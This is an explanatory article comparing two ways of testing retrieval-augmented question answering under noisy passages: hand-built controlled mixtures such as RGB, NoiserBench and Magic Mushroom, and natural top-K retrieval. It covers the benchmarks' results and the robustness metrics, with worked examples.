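# Testing question answering under retrieval noise: controlled passage mixtures and natural top-K retrieval

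## Retrieval noise and the two ways to test for it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages retrieved from a text collection, such as Wikipedia, and generates an answer. The passages can supply facts that the model never learned or learned badly, but some of them will not help. These unhelpful passages are called retrieval noise, and a model is robust to the extent that it still answers well when they are present. Researchers test robustness in two main ways. They either build the model's input by hand, with a known amount of noise, or give the model whatever a real search system returns. The two tests often lead to different conclusions about the same models and the same remedies for noise.

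*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo?" The answer is Lando Calrissian, who lost the ship to Solo in a card game. Here are two five-passage inputs for this question. The passages on the left come from the paper, and those on the right are invented to show what a search system might return.

| Position | Assembled by hand | As a search system might return it |
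|---|---|---|
| 1 | Richard Yates, the novelist (unrelated) | The ship has changed hands several times (on topic, no answer) |
| 2 | Android version history (unrelated) | Calrissian, who lost the ship to Solo at cards (**answer**) |
| 3 | Solo lost the ship to thieves and got it back (on topic, no answer) | Solo lost the ship to thieves and got it back (on topic, no answer) |
| 4 | The ship has changed hands several times (on topic, no answer) | A toy replica of the ship (on topic, no answer) |
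| 5 | Solo won the ship from Calrissian (**answer**) | Solo won the ship from Calrissian (**answer**) |

On the left, exactly one passage contains the answer, and it was deliberately placed last, next to the question. On the right, two passages contain the answer, but a different search system or a slightly reworded question might return none that do.

### From question to answer

Answering questions like this one is a "knowledge-intensive" task, meaning that even people could not do it without consulting a large body of text. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) gathers eleven datasets for five such tasks: open-domain question answering (where the system isn't told where to look), fact checking, dialogue, linking names in a text to their Wikipedia pages, and filling in missing facts about a person or thing. All eleven use the same snapshot of Wikipedia, which has 5.9 million articles.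 Petroni, Piktus and colleagues dropped the development and test examples whose evidence they could not match well to the snapshot, about 18 percent, so every remaining question has its answer somewhere in the collection, which a company searching its own documents can't assume.

A language model can answer some of these questions from what it learned in training, which is called its parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Petroni and colleagues found that the language model BART gave an exactly correct answer 21.75 percent of the time from memory and 41.27 percent of the time with retrieved passages. But retrieval does not always help. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, BART's word-overlap score fell from 20.55 to 17.41 with retrieved passages.

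The retriever scores every passage in the collection against the question and returns the K highest, called the top-K. Sparse retrievers such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question, while dense retrievers turn the question and each passage into vectors and rank passages by dot product. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each passage on a shortlist and reorders them. It can move a good passage up but cannot recover one that the retriever missed. The reader is the language model that receives the final list and writes the answer.

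Two metrics measure search quality. Hit rate at K is the share of questions with at least one relevant passage in the top K. Precision at K is the share of the top K passages that are relevant. The right-hand list above is a hit, with a precision of 2/5 = 0.4. Its noise ratio, the share of irrelevant passages, is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the left-hand list.

Raising K never lowers the hit rate, but it also adds noise. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, Cuconasu and colleagues measured hit rates for BM25 of 30 percent at K = 1, 41 percent at 2, 52 percent at 4 and 67 percent at 10. They counted any passage containing the answer string, so some of these hits are accidental. Going from four passages to ten adds six passages for every question, but only about 14 questions in 100 gain their first passage with the answer. Another 52 already had one, and the remaining 33 or so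 still have none. If the collection holds only one relevant passage for a question, precision cannot exceed 1/K, which is 0.25 at four passages and 0.1 at ten.

### Relevant, distracting and random passages

A relevant passage contains or supports the correct answer, and a "gold" passage is a relevant one that the dataset marks as such. Large collections often repeat a fact, and datasets seldom mark every copy. If an experimenter uses an unmarked copy as noise, the noise will look harmless, or even helpful. To guard against this, *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) excludes a passage from the noise if it contains the answer, or if a separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, classifies the passage as implying the answer.

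Irrelevant passages are broadly either random or distracting. A random passage is drawn blindly from the collection and has nothing to do with the question. A distracting passage is on topic and can mislead. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about the color of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the color of Joséphine's. In practice, they use the retriever's highest-scoring passages that lack the answer, so which passages count as distracting depends on the retriever. The line between the two kinds is blurry, and Amiraz and colleagues replace it with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to answer from an irrelevant passage instead of abstaining.

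A wrong answer does not by itself show that noise caused the error. In the Millennium Falcon example, a reader answered "Han Solo" when given two distracting passages followed by the gold one, but it gave the same answer from the gold passage alone. To attribute an error to noise, an experimenter has to compare answers to the same question with and without the noise, which requires knowing which passages are gold and which are noise.

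### The two designs

A controlled mixture is an input that the experimenter assembles from relevant and irrelevant passages, in set numbers and positions. A natural top-K input is the unedited output of a real retriever, the kind that Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, prefer as closer to practice. The designs differ in who or what decides four things:

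| | Controlled mixture | Natural top-K |
|---|---|---|
| Number of relevant passages | The experimenter sets it, often at one | Varies by question, and may be zero |
| Type of noise | The experimenter chooses it | Whatever the retriever ranks highly by mistake |
| Order | The experimenter sets or shuffles it | The retriever's ranking |
| Questions | Only those with a known relevant passage | Any question, including those where search fails |

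To study noise alongside a relevant passage, Amiraz and colleagues had to drop every question for which their search found no relevant passage. That removed 74 of 2,000 questions from the Natural Questions set and 163 of 1,000 from the WebQuestions set. A deployed system would have had to handle those questions without a relevant passage.

Some experiments fall between these two methods. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test that starts from a retriever's output and swaps each passage, with a fixed probability, for a random one from the collection. The swap rate is not the noise ratio, because the original output already contains noise. With a 40 percent swap rate, an average of 1.2 of the two relevant passages in the right-hand list above would remain, raising the noise ratio from 0.6 to about 0.76.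 Both relevant passages would be replaced in 16 percent of runs.

### HotpotQA, a dataset with both settings

Both designs are older than today's language models. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset with a setting of each kind. It has about 113,000 questions, most of which need two paragraphs to answer. Crowd workers wrote these from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies the singer, Andrew Wood, and the other places him in Malfunkshun. The development and test sets contain only hard questions. A baseline model had answered 60 percent of the two-paragraph questions correctly and with high confidence, and the researchers moved those into the training data.

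In the "distractor" setting, the reader gets ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are gold and eight are distractors, so every input has a noise ratio of 0.8. The distractors come from a Wikipedia search with the question as the query, using bigram tf-idf, a score for shared words and word pairs that gives more weight to rare ones.

In HotpotQA's "full wiki" setting, the system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total. A fast filter cuts these to at most 5,000 candidates, and tf-idf picks the top ten, a number chosen to match the distractor setting. According to the notes to the data files, the gold paragraphs "might or might not be" among the ten because the search system "is pretty basic". Word-matching search supplies the noise in both settings, so they differ mainly in whether the evidence is guaranteed to be present.

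Yang and colleagues trained a reader in the distractor setting and ran it in both. They scored it by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale to 100. On the test sets it reached 58.99 in the distractor setting and 34.40 in full wiki. Those test sets contain different questions, but the development sets share theirs, and there the gap is nearly identical:

| Input to the reader (development set) | Answer F1 |
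|---|---|
| The two gold paragraphs alone | 63.58 |
| Distractor: two gold, eight irrelevant | 58.28 |
| Full wiki: top ten from search | 34.36 |

Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs lowered F1 by about 5 points. Letting search choose the paragraphs lowered it by another 24, with the same reader and the same number of paragraphs. The breakdown by question type suggests that missing evidence was the main cause. On questions that compare two things, F1 fell only from 55.05 to 50.70, because such questions usually name both things and so make the search easy. On questions like the one about Mother Love Bone, where the system must first work out a linking name, F1 fell from 59.09 to 30.42.

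A model can also score well in the distractor setting without the skill the dataset was meant to test. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes a reader that looks at each paragraph separately and so cannot combine two of them. It scored 67.08 in the distractor setting, comparable to the best systems of the time, and 38.06 in full wiki. Presumably, with only ten paragraphs to choose from, the reader could often pick out the answer using just one.

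Later systems have surpassed these scores. The system in *Adaptive Information Seeking for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021), which decides step by step what to search for next, reached 80.5 in the full wiki setting, and *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023) reported 85.04 in the distractor setting. The difference between these figures does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the readers had also improved. The 2021 paper has a cleaner comparison. Its search was already good enough that giving a smaller version of the system perfect judgment about which passages to keep and where to search raised F1 by only about four points, from 76.45 to 80.34.

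In the 2023 experiments, an existing retriever put both gold paragraphs in its top two places for 65.9 percent of full-wiki questions. Reranking its results raised this to 82.2 percent. Reranking could not have raised it above 85.6 percent, because the retriever had not fetched both paragraphs for the remaining questions.

### Reader or system?

One can read the HotpotQA figures as showing that the 2018 reader coped fairly well with noise, losing 5 points, and that the rest of the loss was a separate search problem. On this view, robustness is a trait of the reader. This fits the definition by Yoran and colleagues (2024), which Cao and colleagues quote, that relevant passages should improve a model's performance and irrelevant ones should not hurt it. The definition doesn't mention a retriever, and a controlled mixture seems the natural way to test whether a model meets it.

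The objection to fixed passage mixtures is that the noise a reader model receives in practice depends on the retriever and the collection it searches. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages that stronger retrievers return are more misleading than those from weaker ones. Upgrading the retriever can therefore reduce the amount of noise while making the remaining noise harder to handle, and a score on a fixed mixture would reflect neither change.

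Let *c* be a possible input, meaning a particular set of passages in a particular order. Let *A(c)* be the reader's accuracy on inputs like that one, and *P(c)* the share of questions for which the retriever and the collection together produce such an input. A natural top-K test measures the sum of *P(c)* × *A(c)* over all inputs, while a controlled mixture measures *A(c)* for the few inputs the experimenter chose. If *A* depends on little more than the number of relevant passages, a few well-chosen mixtures are enough to assess a reader for use with any search system. If it depends heavily on which wrong passages appear and what they look like, a reader's score on those mixtures may not hold with a different search system. The disagreement is about whether robustness is a property of the reader alone or of the reader, retriever and corpus together.

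## The case for controlled mixtures

The case for controlled mixtures rests on the two-part definition of robustness in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023). The second part is that irrelevant passages should not hurt the model, and the paper opens with an example that violates it. Asked who plays Jason on the soap opera General Hospital, the language model Llama-2-13B correctly answers "Steve Burton" from memory. It gets the question wrong when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper Barrett.

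A retriever's top ten usually contains both relevant and irrelevant passages, so a question-answering score based on them combines the gain from the relevant passages with the loss from the irrelevant ones. A reader model with a large gain and a large loss can end up with the same score as one that barely responds to either kind of passage. Supporters of controlled mixtures want to measure the gain and the loss separately.

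### Tracing an error to a passage

Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B one passage at a time, which was either the top Google result from Wikipedia, the lowest-ranked result that Google returned (about ninth place on average), or a random passage (the top result for another question). Across five datasets, random passages lowered performance by more than 10 points on average, compared with no passage. Even the top Google result lowered performance on two of the datasets, whose questions don't state the steps needed to answer them ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?").

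They then read 240 cases in which the model had succeeded without a passage and failed with a low-ranked or random one. They judged that the passage had caused the error in 73 percent of these cases. An automatic before-and-after comparison would have attributed the other 27 percent to noise as well.

The type of passage also made a difference. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77 percent of the errors with low-ranked passages, but in only 37 percent of the errors with random ones. Low-ranked passages therefore mostly supplied a wrong answer for the model to copy. An experimenter can find this with little more than a text search when the input contains one passage, but with ten unsorted passages would have to remove them one by one and rerun the question each time, and some passages might cause errors only in combination.

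### Setting the proportions

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark called RGB in which the experimenter sets the noise ratio. They made it in four steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote questions and answers from recent news articles, which the readers were unlikely to have met in training, and the researchers checked them by hand.
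2. For each question, the researchers fetched ten web pages through Google, cut the text into chunks of at most 300 tokens (a little over 200 English words), and used a dense retriever to pick the 30 best matches.
3. They sorted the results into positive documents, which contain the answer, and negative documents, which do not.
4. They drew five documents per question to match the noise ratio. At a ratio of 0.4, the reader gets three positive documents and two negative ones.

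The noise in RGB is therefore real search output. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, it includes reports about the 2021 prize. Chen and colleagues tested six readers on 300 English and 300 Chinese questions. Those readers are long out of date, so the scores now matter mainly for their pattern. These are the accuracies of three of them in English, in percent:

| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
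|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33 | 94.67 | 94.00 | 90.00 | 76.00 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33 | 91.67 | 91.00 | 87.67 | 73.67 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33 | 89.67 | 83.00 | 77.33 | 57.33 |

On RGB, ChatGPT's accuracy fell about 6 points as the noise ratio rose from 0 to 0.6, and another 14 points from 0.6 to 0.8. But the input holds only five documents, so each negative document replaces a positive one. The number of documents containing the answer falls from two at 0.6 to one at 0.8. The larger drop may therefore come from losing the second copy of the answer rather than from the extra noise, and RGB cannot separate the two effects.

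The researchers knew which documents were noise, so they could match wrong answers to them. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, ChatGLM2-6B gave "Apple Reality Pro", a name predicted before the launch, although another document had the real name, Vision Pro. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, which was $18.76 billion, it gave the figure for car sales alone, $16.86 billion.

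Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, kept the evidence fixed and added noise to it. For their benchmark, RAG-Bench, they retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question in three datasets and kept only the questions with at least two relevant passages. That left 9,900 of 16,955 test questions, a sample that probably leans toward questions that are easy to search for. They drew 1,000 from each dataset. The reader gets a relevant passage, either alone or with one of three kinds of noise:

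- a random passage, taken from the search results for another question;
- an on-topic passage, the best match among the ten that lacks the answer;
- a false passage, made by replacing the answer in a relevant passage with a wrong one.

The scores are F1:

| Reader | Relevant passage alone | With random | With on-topic | With false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 |
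| Llama-2-70B | 71.43 | 70.05 | 65.97 | 63.91 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.98 | 72.24 | 70.65 | 69.00 |

Random passages hurt all six readers least and false ones hurt them most. The evidence is the same across each row, so the differences must come from the added passage. Every kind of noise hurt the larger Llama model less than the smaller one, and random passages hardly hurt the larger model at all.

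### Noise that is rare but harmful

A search over Wikipedia presumably returns few passages that state a plausible falsehood. If one question in 200 retrieves such a passage, and the reader gets every such question wrong, its accuracy on natural top-K input would fall by at most half a percentage point, which is easy to miss. With a controlled mixture, an experimenter can include a false passage for every question.

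Chen and colleagues did this in another part of RGB. They collected questions that ChatGPT could mostly answer from memory, retrieved documents for them, and changed the answers in those documents by hand. ChatGPT answered 89 percent of the English questions correctly with no documents and 9 percent with the altered ones. The prompt had warned that the documents might contain errors, but ChatGPT pointed one out only 8 percent of the time.

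One study tested readers on inputs made up entirely of noise, where the right response is to decline to answer. The best reader declined 45 percent of the time in English. Natural top-K retrieval also produces such inputs when the search fails, but someone has to identify them before scoring the refusals.

NoiserBench, introduced by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, covers the widest variety of noise, with seven types. Six affect the passages, and the seventh is a false premise in the question itself, such as asking which country hosted the 1980 football World Cup, which never took place. Wu and colleagues took most of their questions from existing datasets and removed ambiguous ones. Of the relevant passages, they kept only those that a separate model judged at least 80% likely to imply the answer. They then made each question multiple choice, with the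 correct answer, two false answers and "Uncertain" as options.

With the relevant passage alone, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 86.5 percent on average across seven datasets. Adding noise changed that by the following number of points:

| Added noise | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | −41.0 | −52.5 |
| Spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| On topic, no answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
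| Off topic | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Web links or code mixed into the text | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Strings of random words | +3.3 | +1.7 |

Wu and colleagues call the last three types "beneficial", and Cuconasu and colleagues had already reported gains from random passages. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on one model. Adding random words raised the average score of eight readers on RGB's questions by 7.5 points. Llama-2-13B rose from 29.33 to 72.33, while the other seven gained about 2.4 points on average. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so a score of 29 with the answer in the input suggests that Llama-2-13B had trouble with the answer format. Wu and colleagues suggest that more standardized answers are one reason for the gains.

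The effect of false statements also depends on how the experimenter makes them. They lowered F1 by 5 to 14 points in RAG-Bench, and accuracy by 41 and 52 points in NoiserBench. The two benchmarks used different readers and metrics, but they also produced the false statements differently. For RAG-Bench, Fang and colleagues changed the answer in an existing passage. For NoiserBench, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write new evidence for a false answer, checked that it supported that answer, and offered false answers among the options. A claim that a reader is robust to false passages is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the passages.

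### Keeping the reader's memory out

A model that answers correctly despite noise may have ignored the passages and relied on what it learned in training. RGB used recent news stories to prevent this, but later models learn old news in training. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about datasets of obscure facts, which newer models may memorize.

They solve this by changing the facts. They start from about 16,000 facts, each consisting of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as an Olympic Games, its host country and the country's name. A language model writes a passage about the entity with the value left blank. The researchers then fill the blank with different values of the same type, which changes the correct answer. In the main experiments, they ran every question with three values and averaged the results. If the three values differ, a reader that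 always answers from memory will be wrong at least twice.

The method also lets researchers grade noise by how close it is to the question. For a question about the 2016 Olympics, weak noise would be a passage about an unrelated subject, such as a film award. Moderate noise would be about another Olympic Games, and hard noise would describe the Olympics in general, with statements that may conflict with the facts of 2016. The main experiments use four weak, four moderate and one hard passage per question. The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions.

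Larger readers were not always better at picking out the right information. Smaller ones sometimes did better because they copied the passage word for word, while larger ones paraphrased and dropped details. GPT-4 models, for instance, tended to give only the month and year of an event when the passage also gave the day. Such omissions have little to do with resisting noise, but they lower the score just as errors caused by noise do.

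PRGB and RGB can also give opposite marks for the same behavior. A reader that repeats an invented value from the passage is right in PRGB but wrong in RGB's test with altered documents. A bank that wants answers strictly from its own documents would prefer PRGB's rule, while a service that searches the open web would prefer RGB's. The experimenter has to choose one rule before calling a reader robust.

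### Scores that survive a change of retriever

When Yoran and colleagues replaced Google with ColBERTv2, an open-source retriever, they saw similar trends but lower accuracy overall. If one paper tests its reader with Google and another tests a different reader with ColBERTv2, someone comparing the results could easily mistake the effect of the retriever for a difference between the readers. Google's results also change over time, so even the original experimenters may be unable to repeat a test exactly. Testing every reader on the same fixed set of inputs avoids both problems.

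This is partly why RGB remains in use. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses it instead of general question-answering datasets such as HotpotQA because its controlled noise allows "direct measurement" of how sensitive a model is to inconsistent retrieval.

Fixed inputs have a cost, since a public test can end up in training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, withheld 1,074 single-hop and 560 multi-hop questions from publication for this reason. (A multi-hop question needs facts from more than one passage.)

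### Who chooses the proportions?

The obvious objection to all these benchmarks is that the experimenter chooses the proportion of irrelevant passages. No search system returns exactly four irrelevant passages out of five for every question. Averaging scores across RGB's five noise ratios would treat each ratio as equally common, which may never be the case in practice.

NoisyBench, from January 2026, illustrates how much an average can hide. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven readers on eleven datasets. Only three of these involve answering questions from retrieved passages, while the others cover reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four versions: without noise, with random documents, with unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that looks helpful but is not.

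They report performance drops of up to 80 percent. The largest drop was for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score, and one of this model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the eleven scores would have fallen by about 45 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest reader without noise, fell by 38 percent on the harmonic mean and would have fallen by 29 percent on an ordinary average.

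On the three retrieval datasets, random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by at most 3 points. Hard negatives barely changed its score on SealQA (65.6 to 64.0) but cut it from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG. The pattern was reversed for gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 60.4 to 37.6 on SealQA but only from 77.0 to 72.4 on MultihopRAG. Because hard negatives hurt the two models on different datasets, a single average is not enough to choose between them.

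Defenders of controlled mixtures reply that the result to look at is the whole curve of scores across noise ratios. Zhang and colleagues designed Magic Mushroom to produce such curves. It has 7,468 single-hop questions from Natural Questions and 3,925 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. For each question there are ten relevant passages, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4, and a stock of four kinds of noise:

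- "distracting" noise, which copies a relevant passage but replaces the answer with a wrong one (a narrower meaning than the usual one);
- "low quality" noise, with false details or broken formatting;
- "inconsequential" noise, which is true and on topic but does not help;
- "irrelevant" noise, taken from pages about other questions.

Researchers can fill the reader's ten places with any combination. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew the noise at random, so that about a third of it was false copies. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores for single-hop questions, out of 100:

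| Reader | No passages | 0% noise | 50% noise | 90% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 75.0 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

All three readers still did better with one relevant passage among ten than they did from memory. When none of the passages were relevant, they did far worse than from memory, so they fail the second part of Yoran and colleagues' definition. An average across the columns would hide this difference.

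Zhang and colleagues report that performance collapses once more than half the passages are noise. As in RGB, each noise passage displaces a relevant one. At the proportions they used, false copies outnumber true ones once noise reaches about 76 percent, so the readers may partly be giving whichever answer appears more often. In separate runs with only one kind of noise, the steep decline began at around 90 percent noise for every kind except the false copies, which fits this explanation.

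The curve also changes how we judge remedies. One remedy, SKR, first asks the model whether it needs outside information and uses the passages only if the answer is yes. With SKR, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.5 with no noise, 38.4 at 90 percent noise and 36.7 at 100 percent. SKR helps only when the input contains nothing relevant, and hurts otherwise.

Whether to use SKR depends on how often the search fails. If the search finds nothing relevant for a share *x* of questions and exactly one relevant passage in ten for the rest, SKR gains 36.7 − 18.0 = 18.7 points on the failures and loses 44.9 − 38.4 = 6.5 on the others. It therefore helps overall when 18.7*x* is greater than 6.5(1 − *x*), or when *x* is above about 26 percent. If half the passages are relevant whenever the search succeeds, the threshold rises to about 65 percent. The BM25 search that Cuconasu and colleagues measured found nothing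 relevant in ten passages for 33 percent of questions, which is between the two thresholds. This calculation assumes that noise in a real system harms answers as much as noise in the benchmark.

That assumption is a weak point, because a noise ratio does not determine a score. Zhang and colleagues built four scenarios with different blends of noise, which they based on a rough count of what retrievers return in different subject areas. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did in each, on its own and with the best of four remedies:

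| Scenario | Relevant | False copies | Other noise | No remedy | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 46.8 | CRAG, 54.8 |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75.2 | Chain-of-Note, 75.6 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 69.9 | Chain-of-Note, 74.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 47.5 | DRAGIN, 48.0 |

CRAG checks the retrieved passages before the reader uses them, Chain-of-Note has the model write notes on them before answering, and DRAGIN retrieves only when the model's confidence is low. Scenarios 1 and 2 have the same noise ratio, 0.7, but their scores differ by 28 points and the best remedy is different for each. Scenario 3 has more noise than scenario 1, but its score is much higher because less of the noise is false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test at one fixed noise level gives "only partial insights".

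The results for multi-hop questions are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.1 on them without passages and 51.2 with ten passages that were all supposed to be noise, so some of those passages evidently helped. GPT-4 made the false copies of paragraphs without seeing the question, so an altered paragraph might still contain one of the facts needed to answer it. Part of the gain may also come from guessing, since Llama declined to answer 52 percent of the questions without passages and only about 12 percent with them. In either case, identifying which passage caused an error requires correct labels, and the more text a language model writes for the benchmark, the more labels there are to check.

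## The case for testing on natural top-K results

In a natural top-K test, the experimenter runs a real search, gives the reader model the top K passages, and compares its answer with a reference answer. Nobody has to label the passages or invent plausible falsehoods. Cao and colleagues at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan tested eleven language models this way in May 2025. They argue that hand-built inputs do not resemble what retrievers fetch, so scores on them misstate the risk that users face.

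A controlled mixture can overstate or understate how much noise will affect a deployed system. Rare noise hardly changes a natural score, which supporters of controlled mixtures see as a flaw, but someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs a score that weights noise by how often it occurs. In a collection full of misinformation, harmful passages would be common, and they would affect the natural score accordingly.

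Mixtures can also make a system look safer than it is, because they usually leave out the questions for which search fails. In a mixture of fixed size, such as RGB's, raising the noise ratio also removes relevant passages. A real system raises its noise ratio mainly by retrieving more passages, and the longer list still contains everything in the shorter one. Suppose a search finds two relevant passages in its top five and four in its top twenty. The noise ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the number of relevant passages doubles, whereas the same rise in RGB halves that number. A drop in accuracy on RGB is therefore weak evidence of how accuracy changes when a system retrieves more passages.

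Cao and colleagues start by asking whether retrieval always beats answering from memory, whether more passages are always better, and whether their order matters. Anyone building such a system has to answer these questions. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) lists much the same choices: whether to use retrieval, how much to retrieve, and how to integrate the results.

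### The experiment

Cao and colleagues took 1,500 questions from three datasets and searched for answers in a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia, split into 20 million chunks. They used two retrievers, BM25 and a dense one, and gave the reader model between 5 and 100 passages in three orders. They also tested three prompting strategies.

At large K, natural top-K results are noisier than most controlled mixtures. If Wikipedia has only three relevant chunks for a question, the noise ratio at K = 100 is at least 0.97, while the highest ratio in the RGB test described earlier is 0.8.

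For a single value of K, testing every combination of question, retriever, order, reader and prompt produces 297,000 answers. That is too many to grade by hand, so Cao and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its grades matched GPT-4o's 93 percent of the time.

### Three measures of robustness

Each of the three questions has its own metric. Let *f(q, K, o)* be 1 if the reader answers question *q* correctly from the top *K* passages in order *o*, and 0 otherwise. Define *f(q, 0)* the same way for when the reader answers without passages.

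**No-degradation rate** is the share of all combinations of *q*, *K* and *o* for which

*f(q, K, o)* ≥ *f(q, 0)*.

The only way to fail is to be right from memory and wrong with the passages.

**Retrieval size robustness** compares each *K* with the smaller ones. It is the share of combinations, leaving out the smallest *K*, for which

*f(q, K, o)* ≥ *f(q, K′, o)* for every *K′* < *K*.

A reader fails here if it loses an answer that it had with a shorter list.

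**Retrieval order robustness** is the average, over all questions and values of *K*, of

1 − 2*σ(q, K)*,

where *σ(q, K)* is the standard deviation of *f(q, K, o)* across the orders. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the factor of 2 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1.

Here is an invented example with one question, which the reader answers correctly from memory:

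| | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | right | wrong | right |
| Order 2 | right | right | right |
| Order 3 | right | right | wrong |

Seven of the nine answers are at least as good as the answer from memory, so the no-degradation rate is 7/9, or 78 percent.

For size robustness, the K = 5 column is only a point of comparison, which leaves six cases to score. The reader fails two of them, order 1 at K = 10 and order 3 at K = 50, so it scores 4/6, or 67 percent. Order 1 passes at K = 50 because the reader has recovered the answer.

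The K = 5 column has no variation, so its order robustness score is 1. At K = 10 the marks are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of √(2/9) ≈ 0.471, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.471 ≈ 0.06. The K = 50 column also has one wrong answer and gets the same score. The average of the three scores is 37 percent.

The same nine answers thus produce scores of 78, 67 and 37 percent. The order metric is the harshest because, with three orders and right-or-wrong marks, each question at each K scores 1 if the verdict stays the same and only 0.06 if it changes. An overall order score of 80 percent would mean that the verdict changed with the order in about 21 percent of cases, and 90 percent would mean about 11 percent.

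### Results

All eleven models scored above 80 percent for robustness, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90 percent. More passages usually helped. Performance held up much better than on Magic Mushroom, where it declined steeply.

Yet the readers still lost answers they could have kept. Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large lost about 14 percent of the questions it should have kept. They also estimated how well each model would do if it were perfectly robust, and found that large gains remain possible question by question.

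For the no-degradation rate, the size of this gain follows from the definition. A failure is a question that the reader answers correctly from memory but incorrectly with passages, so eliminating failures would raise its accuracy with passages by exactly their share of all questions. For example, a reader with 65 percent accuracy with passages and a no-degradation rate of 90 percent would reach 75 percent accuracy without failures. Many of the remedies in the previous section achieved less than ten points, so even a reader with a rate of 90 percent has considerable room to improve.

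Gaining those points is harder because the system would have to determine, for each question, whether its memory or the passages are more reliable. SKR relies on a similar judgment, and it usually hurt performance on Magic Mushroom.

### High scores without good answers

A model that is always wrong scores 100 percent on all three metrics. It never does worse with passages than without, never loses an answer as K grows, and gives equally bad answers in every order. A model that ignores the passages and always gives the same answer from memory also gets a perfect score. Neither would be any use as a reader. In the invented example below, the reader with the lowest no-degradation rate is clearly the best one:

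| Reader | Right from memory | Right with passages | No-degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignores the passages | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Uses the passages, with some losses | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The same effect makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. Llama-3-8B scored higher for robustness than Llama-3-70B. Cao and colleagues explain that a model that knows more can lose more answers. On Magic Mushroom's single-hop questions, the similar Llama-3.1 models got 36.8 and 54.8 percent right without passages. If retrieval made each of them lose one in ten of the answers it knew, the smaller model would have a no-degradation rate of 96.3 percent and the larger one 94.5 percent. The larger model would look less robust even though both were equally likely to lose an answer they knew. Dividing each model's losses by its accuracy without passages would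 give 10 percent for both.

High no-degradation rates are also easier to reach than they seem. If a reader answers 40 percent of questions correctly from memory and 60 percent with passages, and the two outcomes are independent, it will be right from memory but wrong with passages on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of questions, giving a no-degradation rate of 84 percent. Real outcomes are not independent, because questions that are hard from memory tend to be hard with passages too, but 84 percent is still a more sensible baseline for such a reader than zero.

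The order metric has a much lower baseline. If the same reader's three answers to a question were independent, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the verdicts would differ in 72 percent of cases and the score would be about 32 percent. A high order score is therefore much stronger evidence of consistency than an equally high no-degradation rate.

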